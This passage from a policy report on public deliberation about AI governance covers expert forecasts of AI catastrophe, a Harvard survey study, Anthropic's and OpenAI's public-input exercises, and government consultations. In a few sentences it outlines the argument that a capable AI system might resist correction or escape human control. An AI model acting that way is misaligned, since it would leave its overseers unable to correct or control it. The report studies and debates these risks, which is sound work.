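| Who wrote the recommendations | The members | The University, from participants' cards |

Both exercises sit near the bottom of Roberts and colleagues' ranking because the organisers chose the speakers. The London members had the advantage of being a short walk from dozens of other speakers at the Fringe. Connected by Data could have turned its programme into the menu that Roberts and colleagues recommend by letting members choose some of their sessions after the first day and by adding two or three people from the government's summit. Members already had questions, but the one about weapons of mass destruction came up on the final morning, too late to invite someone to answer it.

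## How uncertainty about AI catastrophe is presented to participants

Connected by Data learned too late to bring in a specialist that its panel wanted to hear about AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Members would soon have asked a specialist how likely such a disaster was, and the answer would have depended heavily on which specialist they asked. Organisers who want a panel to weigh catastrophic risk have to decide how to present a probability that experts disagree about.

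### A known chance, thin evidence and no agreed method

Someone rolling a die does not know what will come up, but knows the chance of a six is one in six. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 30 times and lost one patient knows the chance of death less precisely. The best guess is about 3%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. Statisticians broadly agree on how to calculate that range, and more operations will narrow it.

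People disagree about how to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. No machine has ever taken control from humanity, so there are no cases to count. One forecaster might start from how rarely new technologies have killed people on a huge scale and arrive at a tiny probability. Another might start from the argument that a system more capable than people would resist correction if its goals differed from theirs, and arrive at a large one. Forecasters also mean different things by "doom", as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, with some meaning extinction and others a permanent loss of power.

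*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested whether discussion could resolve disagreements about AI risk among 22 forecasters and specialists. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm and the concerned group gave 40%, so a good part of their disagreement is about how soon the harm would happen.

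In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts of AI progress and found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a single expert would therefore have to give participants a wide range to be honest.

### What experts have estimated

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Each answered one of three similar questions about the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing this outcome, and 10% when it was about human inability to control AI causing it. The second probability should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster.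 Different people answered the two questions, which could explain the gap, but more likely the wording made researchers picture a danger they would otherwise have discounted.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the figures for AI. The most recent estimates come from a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

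| Who, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Experts, 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
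| Experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

"Slow" means that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. By 2030 the gap between the two scenarios is even wider, at 0.08% for slow and 1% for rapid. The experts' worry therefore depends heavily on how capable AI becomes, which is a separate question from whether machines turn hostile.

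Readers cannot tell from the table whether experts have become more worried, because the participants and the questions changed each time. The selection of participants also matters. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Experts agree far more about smaller disasters. The 2026 survey asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public. A panel that hears only extinction figures would not learn that even the sceptical forecasters expect serious harm.

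### A number, a range, a map or a scenario

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026)). A single number is easy to remember and compare, which is its main advantage in a briefing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that it sounds scientific although no data lie behind it. That is fair, though listeners still learn how worried one well-informed person is. The timeframe can also change in retelling. Shendruk's own article turns "within the next decade" into "by 2030" a few lines later, which would make the claim much more drastic.

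Describing a risk in words avoids false precision but is more ambiguous than giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One panel member could take that as 2% and another as 40%.

Lay people's probability estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked for the likelihood of extinction on a slider that started at 0 and moved in steps of 1%. Anyone who shared the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% had to choose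 between "impossible" and 1%, about eight times their estimate. If organisers ask members for a probability before and after a session, the answers may reflect the question format as much as the members' views.

A range, such as "from 0.12% to 20%", reflects the state of knowledge better, but people tend to look for the middle of a range, and this one has no meaningful middle. The average of the two figures is about 10%, and the geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by a large factor, is about 1.5%, but neither is anyone's considered opinion.

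Organisers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce members' trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. This supports using ranges, but the facts tested concerned subjects such as immigration, where measurements exist. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experiments and found that ranges of error did no harm, whereas disagreement among scientists often did. The AI range reflects disagreement, so presenting it numerically may not preserve trust once members ask where its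 two ends came from.

Participants will ask why experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and organizers can answer by showing them who disagrees and why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people may fail to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to learn the arguments. Organizers can also show participants some common ground, since 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

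Lay people can sensibly discuss some of the disagreements. In the 2026 forecasts, optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but they differed over whether early disasters would push governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Panel members have lived through a pandemic and several financial scandals, and have views on how governments respond to warnings.

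A map of the disagreements takes time to explain, perhaps half a day, and whoever draws it decides which disagreements to include. If it gives each camp a box of the same size, it also suggests that the camps are equally large. Organisers face the same problem when they choose speakers.

Scenarios are stories about how events might unfold. The UK government (2023) attached a set of them, looking ahead to 2030, to its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a better-known one, *AI 2027*, which follows a race to superintelligence month by month. The article criticises such stories for treating the public as people for elites to protect. Scenarios also have a more practical drawback in briefings, because adding detail makes a story feel more likely while making it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an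 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Scenarios are still the best way to show *how* something could go wrong, which a percentage cannot do. A panel needs several, including some in which AI disappoints, and some idea of how likely each one is. The virtual worlds panel's collages of 2050 did not include this.

A mini-public that lasts four days or more should start with a map of the disagreement that shows who holds each estimate and why. Scenarios can then illustrate the points of dispute. The worst option is to give participants a single percentage without this context.

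### The Harvard study

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers the most direct evidence of what happens when an audience hears the argument that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Another 13 minutes or so went to the audience. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

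About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an optional, anonymous phone survey both before and after the event. In one question, participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, *assuming* that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They picked one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each.

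The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The jump in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change. Those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, and the median of 89 people is the 45th answer when all the answers are ranked. If 44 people had been above 60% before the talk and 45 afterwards, one person's change of mind would have moved the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The rise from 93% to 96% on the global priority question comes to about two people.

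The condition in the question also matters. Someone who answers 70% but thinks there is an even chance that governments will remove the danger has an overall estimate of 35%. Kestin and Soares point out that the condition may have pushed answers above those in the 2023 survey of researchers, where the median was 5%.

| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
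|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

This audience was not a mini-public. Its members were not drawn by lot, heard one speaker and had no small-group discussion. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and nearly half of this audience said they had read or heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about global priority, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. A further 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because the talk did not persuade them.

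The study had no control group, which is less of a problem here than in a poll that runs for weeks, because no news story could have changed many opinions in an hour. But people may answer differently the second time because they have had time to think, or because the speaker is still in the room. A second audience that heard a sceptic would have shown how much of the shift came from Soares's arguments.

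Despite these limits, the table shows a useful pattern. Estimates did not differ by familiarity before the event, but they did afterwards, because newcomers had changed their estimates and experienced people mostly had not. (Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end, when some people may have decided that they had known less than they thought.) Newcomers' confidence also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after an hour in which nobody could check any claims. In the Stanford and Norwegian polls, briefings on the uses of AI made participants more favourable to it, and at Harvard a briefing on its dangers made newcomers more afraid. Because most members of a mini-public are newcomers, an organiser who schedules only one of these kinds of briefing can expect the panel's views to shift in the same direction.

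### No mini-public on catastrophe so far

No mini-public from 2024 to 2026 that is documented in English appears to have focused on extinction or loss of human control. The Swiss assembly, which set its own agenda, came closest. The EPFL AI Center reports that members dropped one of their eight groups of issues as a separate theme, but does not name it. The preamble describes AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but none of the five final issues is about control of advanced systems.

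Other events used similar names without following the method. In late 2025 Project Save the World, a peace group, held five weeks of conversations on AI and presented the last one as an example of how citizens' assemblies work, but the participants were members who had signed up and promised to study at home (Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, lists a "Pro-Human Assembly 2026" among its communications projects, but the listing doesn't mention a lottery.

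More has been planned than carried out. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, was still designing its community assemblies. That month *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay co-written with Audrey Tang, called for a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, that would be the first to ask directly how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

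### Choosing without an agreed probability

Such an assembly would not need to agree on the probability of catastrophe. The Harvard answers are some evidence of this. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%, yet 93% wanted it treated as a global priority, so at least 36% held both views.

Three members might estimate the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%, 2% and 20%, and agree to count the loss as 10,000 units, in the same units as costs. One proposal is to build the means to slow AI development if necessary, such as inspections and a way to verify that companies comply. This would cost 1 unit and remove a tenth of the risk. The other is to halt development for some years, which would cost 500 units and remove half the risk. The expected gain from each measure is the probability of catastrophe times the loss times the share of risk removed.

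| Member's estimate | Expected gain from the tools (cost 1) | Expected gain from the halt (cost 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 2% | 20 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 1,000 |

All three should support the tools, which they can adopt unanimously while still arguing about the probability. Only the most worried should support the halt, because it is justified only for someone who puts the probability above 10%.

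The agreement depends on invented figures. If the tools removed a hundredth of the risk, the sceptic would vote no. A member who thinks the probability is zero will never accept any burden to reduce it. Reversibility also needs care, because a government that lifts a halt cannot undo the delay to medicines. A less burdensome measure may also replace the one that the most worried member thinks necessary, so that member has good reason to ask for a fixed date on which the group reconsiders.

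Employees of the leading AI companies took roughly this position in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to pace automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Landemore and Tang add that inspectors hired by the companies cannot reassure a rival government. In a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

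A panel could usefully say how large a chance of disaster people will accept, and in exchange for which benefits. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* recommends assemblies for this kind of value judgement, but not for diagnosing an urgent technical incident.

### Briefings that age

The evidence a mini-public on AI considers also changes while it meets, a problem that a mini-public on wind farms does not have. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the record at the time was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR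 published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

Cyberattacks show the same trend. The AI Security Institute finds that the length of tasks advanced models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened. If the length doubles every four months, then by a panel's last session, models can complete tasks almost three times as long as those described in material written six months earlier.

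Policy can also change soon after a forecast is made. The experts in the May and June survey gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a release, because the models were already out, but a panel member who had read only the forecast would have had a poor idea of how governments were acting. Even the newest expert figures in the table above, which come from this survey, predate the Hugging Face incident in July.

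The arguments about why a capable AI system might resist control change much more slowly than measurements of AI systems. Organisers can print the arguments in the information kit, date every claim about what AI systems can do, and hand out a new page of results, vetted by the people who checked the kit, at the start of each weekend.

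## What companies and governments did with the results

A panel can hear up-to-date evidence and write careful recommendations, but somebody else has to carry them out. Uptake, which is what a company or authority does with the results it receives, has four levels.

| Level | What the recipient does | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Confirms that it received the results | A speech or paragraph that mentions them, even if it would fit any results |
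| Answered point by point | Accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives a reason | A published list |
| Adopted in part | Changes a rule or plan because of the results | A difference between the old and new versions that matches a recommendation |
| Binding | Promises beforehand to do what participants decide | A law, contract or public pledge that predates the exercise |

Partial adoption is the hardest to prove, because the company or government may already have been planning the change. It can also adopt the recommendations it likes without explaining why it dropped the others.

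### Anthropic's two constitutions

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers by how well they fit the principles, and developers use these comparisons to adjust its behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write such a list. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe what they believe is the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

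They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements on Polis and could add their own only after casting at least 30 votes, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, 275 of which remained after moderation.

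Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by how well it did in both:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.57, below the researchers' cut-off of 0.723, so it stays out of the constitution even though about 83% of all voters support it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and gets in.

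*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose govern everyone. The formula addresses part of the objection, since neither group can outvote the other. But it protects only minorities large and united enough for the software to detect as a group.

The cut-off also gave Anthropic's existing constitution some influence over the public's. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the company's document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95. They matched the number because a constitution of similar length and density was more likely to work with their training method.

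Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own. The public's model did as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers measured. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow specific principles. Nobody can therefore trace the lower bias to a particular public principle.

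Anthropic trained a research model on the public's full constitution but did not do the same for Claude, its product. It later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

Participants were writing rules for a chatbot, and the moderators removed statements that such rules could not put into effect. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because training a chatbot on a principle does not give it a way to contact the police. They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic stop building more powerful models.

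In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude. Company staff wrote it with comments from outside experts but without a public process. In it, Anthropic forbids Claude to help anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, or to assist an attempt to disempower humanity.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI has run more public-input programmes than any other AI company. In 2023 it agreed to reply to the risk ranking by 1,000 Americans, but did not agree to act on it. That May it also offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically which rules AI systems should follow "within the bounds defined by the law" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

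OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the ten teams learned. Many found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved. One team, Collective Dialogues, wrote guidelines that won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But in each of its sessions, a few people thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions for any reason, and majority voting produced rules that they strongly opposed.

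The public's role here was to help test methods. OpenAI committed to forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape the models, but it did not promise to adopt the guidelines that the teams produced. On the scale of uptake, the guidelines rank as "acknowledged".

In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies for its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the participants were not yet representative, but their views had already influenced some changes.

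OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August, a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. For each prompt on a sensitive subject, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared the two rankings.

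People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. If this figure is the share of answer pairs that both ranked in the same order, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI concedes that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec matching people's preferences. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

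OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences but rejected changes on erotica and on political content tailored to particular people. One reason OpenAI gave was that participants had judged single conversations and could not see whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. The company also published the rejected proposals.

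This is the best-documented case of an AI company acting on the results, since OpenAI responded to the proposals and adopted some of them. But OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also chose the prompts, so participants could only influence the subjects it had picked.

Public input also had the least influence on rules about severe harm. The Model Spec ranks its rules, and OpenAI wrote that it would be less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranked rules, especially those at the platform level, which bind both developers and users. The firm limits on dangerous uses, such as help with weapons, rank near the top. A company has good reasons not to change these limits because of a survey of 1,000 people. As a result, though, the public had the most say over tone and taste.

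In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presented collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. OpenAI released its next major revision of the spec on 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

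OpenAI presented this revision as a product of its own work on value alignment, whereas it had built its 2025 explanation around a survey. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of labour in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work. People therefore have influence as customers, which leaves out anyone who never uses ChatGPT but would suffer in a catastrophe. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the versions line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, though it lists a new classification of risks among the changes. A company could ask a mini-public how to classify risks and how much of each to accept.

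### Three government consultations

Governments have mostly asked for opinions about AI through open consultations, in which anyone can comment. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three, in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concluded that none of the governments had been truly responsive.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Powerful models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
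| Open for | About five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% |
| What followed | A report to the White House | A final roadmap six days later | An interim response five months later |

The American consultation is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked about "dual-use foundation models", powerful systems with both useful and harmful uses, and about what happens when companies publish a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public, nobody can recall them. The agency posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Its head later said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns",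 without saying what they were. The final report did not show how comments had affected its conclusions.

Colombia's science ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But the final roadmap kept the structure and content of the draft and did not mark any changes.

Australia's response deserves a higher rating than Aaronson and Moreno give it. They rate all three governments the same, as having informed, consulted and acknowledged the public. Yet by their own account, the Australian government set out people's concerns next to the measures it proposed and replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. This comes close to a point-by-point answer. After submissions had called for specialist oversight, the government also set up an expert group to design safeguards for AI. This is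 plausibly a case of partial adoption, though the group lasted only until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno base their verdict on the Spectrum of Public Participation, a scale practitioners use that runs from informing people to letting them make the final decision. Their stricter standard is whether the comments changed policy, which is reasonable to ask of a government. A government may also read a comment, reject it for good reasons and say so, and commenters would probably prefer that to silence.

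A mini-public solves some of the problems of government consultations. A lottery reaches people who do not follow government websites, and a briefing prepares them for the subject. Officials can also write a proper answer more easily, because they receive a short list of recommendations with a vote on each, instead of hundreds of contradictory letters. But a mini-public does not oblige officials to reply. The European Commission acted on only a few of the recommendations from its panel on virtual worlds, and Taiwan's ministry did not show that its poll had changed the anti-fraud bill. Experience may have taught people to expect little. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which 32% of citizens thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

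### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is the most ambitious attempt to secure a permanent recipient for the results of public deliberation. The campaign published its white paper on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance* (2026), the white paper was written by people from the university, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Iswe Foundation.

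The campaign wants hundreds of community assemblies worldwide to discuss AI and pass their conclusions to decision-makers. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of international bodies to create "docking points", formal occasions for hearing and considering the results. He asks funders to pay for the assemblies and the institutions that connect them, and practitioners to prepare good briefing materials. The campaign also launched a case book of more than 80 examples of public participation in AI.

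The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a mandate to discuss international cooperation and share good practice (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). It has no power to make rules. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement: the promise of AI for development, the gaps in computing power and skills between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation (UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Neither citizens' deliberation nor extreme risk is one of the four.

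Two days after the Dialogue opened, 180 people from campaign groups, universities, governments and companies met at the UN's Geneva offices. They concluded that international bodies had created places to talk but had not explained how outside input shapes decisions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). They also asked for agreed red lines and for duties on developers to keep AI systems controllable. The request for duties concerns long-term risk and went to a forum that includes most of the world's governments, but it came from professionals representing organisations rather than people selected by lottery.

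The next meetings are fixed, but a place for citizens at them is not.

| Event | What the organisers have announced | What campaigners want |
|---|---|---|
| Second UN Global Dialogue, New York, May 2027 | Date and place | Docking points, and a regular role for public participation |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21 and 22 June 2027 | Preparatory events and consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society | Docking points, and money for groups that cannot afford to travel |

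The Swiss announcement, on the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) page *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), gives the summit's two aims as using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy and safe. The consultations could include a citizens' panel, since Switzerland already has organisers who can run one, but the government has not promised one. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) gathered proposals from interested groups and recommended that the Swiss prepare the summit by working in several languages and regions, though the government has no duty to follow this advice. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that the most consistent request for the summit was funding for civil society groups to attend.

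AI summits give citizens' assemblies only a weak route into policy, even when the host is willing. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* notes that the series still relies on informal structures and on agendas set by each host, which limits its long-term effect on policy. An agreement with Switzerland to give assembly results a formal place at its summit would not bind the next host.

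The campaign is also short of money and time. At the end of July 2026, Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget, but repeated the aim of holding hundreds of assemblies before the next Dialogue. That left about nine months to raise funds, train facilitators and hold the meetings. Davies was optimistic that the campaign could do this, though the People's Panel on AI, which he had helped set up quickly, was a single small group.

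### What gets adopted, and who could act on catastrophic risk

After these exercises, OpenAI reworded guidance on political content, Australia appointed a temporary expert group, and the Commission supported teacher training and forums for cooperation. Each change was cheap, easy to reverse and within the recipient's existing powers and plans. Recommendations that would have required recipients to spend money or give up freedom were less likely to be adopted, among them the more demanding proposals from the virtual worlds panel. Taiwan's fines for platforms are an exception, though the government did not have to pay them.

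There are too few cases to prove a pattern, and the recipients may have been right to reject some of the costly proposals. But anyone who wants to use a mini-public to limit catastrophic risk should expect this resistance, because slowing the release of a powerful model costs the company money and, in a race between countries, puts its government at a disadvantage.

| Exercise | What people were asked about | Uptake | What the recipient could do about catastrophic risk |
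|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk ranking, 2023 | Which risks matter most | A promised reply | Test, delay or withhold its own models |
| Anthropic's collective constitution, 2023 | Chatbot behaviour | Adopted in part | The same |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | How to set rules for model behaviour | Acknowledged | The same |
| American consultation, 2024 | Publishing the weights of powerful models | Acknowledged | Advise the White House |
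| Australian consultation, 2023 | Rules for safe AI | Answered, adopted in part | Regulate systems sold in Australia |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | The best answer to a prompt | Answered, adopted in part | Test, delay or withhold its own models |

Only the ranking and the American consultation touched on catastrophic risk, and neither was a mini-public. In the ranking, a representative sample of lay people came closer than any other to putting a long-term risk before someone with power to act, because OpenAI agreed to discuss a list that included worries about AI takeover. But the participants had no briefing, and one company could not have stopped its competitors.

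Elsewhere, recommendations on controlling AI did not reach a body with the power to carry them out. The People's Panel on AI asked for a global governing body, which does not exist. The Swiss assembly asked for limits on what AI systems decide on their own, but the most capable systems come from companies in other countries. The European Union has the authority to act, because its AI Act puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the Belgian panel that met as the law was being finished made no recommendation about loss of control. Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly on the pace of AI would address the right question, but no one has commissioned it. The docking points that the Citizens' Track is seeking would connect assemblies to a forum that can discuss a limit on risk but cannot impose one.

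## Whether deliberation can legitimately set alignment priorities

Even a forum that could impose a limit on risk would need a reason to adopt the one an assembly recommended. Advocates of assemblies reply that such a recommendation is legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently. Their argument runs like this:

1. Ranking AI risks involves value judgements, and experts have no special authority over values.
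2. The people who bear the risks should have a say.
3. A briefed random sample shows what the public would think if it were informed.
4. The sample's judgement should therefore guide, or even bind, those who build and regulate AI.

### Value judgements and disputed probabilities

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained his company's approach to safety guardrails by saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, according to Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026). This is a value judgement, because an engineer may know better than anyone which bad things are likely, but that knowledge does not determine how many are worth accepting. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

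However, a ranking of risks also depends on how likely each risk is, and experts know more about that than a panel of 40 residents. Members who rank loss of control last may dread it but think it won't happen. If they think so because a briefing misled them, their ranking is a mistake and nobody has reason to defer to it. Experts' deep disagreement about catastrophe makes such mistakes harder to correct, since nobody can tell the panel which estimate is right.

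One reply is a version of Christiano's division of labour, in which panel members decide how large a chance of disaster they would tolerate and specialists estimate whether a given system stays below it. But combining the specialists' estimates requires another value judgement. Suppose the panel sets a limit of 1%, and five assessors put the risk from a new model at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.8%, 4% and 20%. The median estimate, 0.8%, is within the limit, but the mean, about 5%, exceeds it.

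| Rule for combining the estimates | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Take the middle estimate | 0.8% | Allow |
| Take the average | About 5% | Stop |
| Require four of the five to find the risk below the limit | Only three do | Stop |

Statisticians have views on these rules, but the choice depends largely on whether one would rather risk stopping a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. A panel can make that choice if someone points out that there is one to make. The claim about values therefore applies to some of what looks like technical work, but not to the estimates themselves.

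### Who counts as affected

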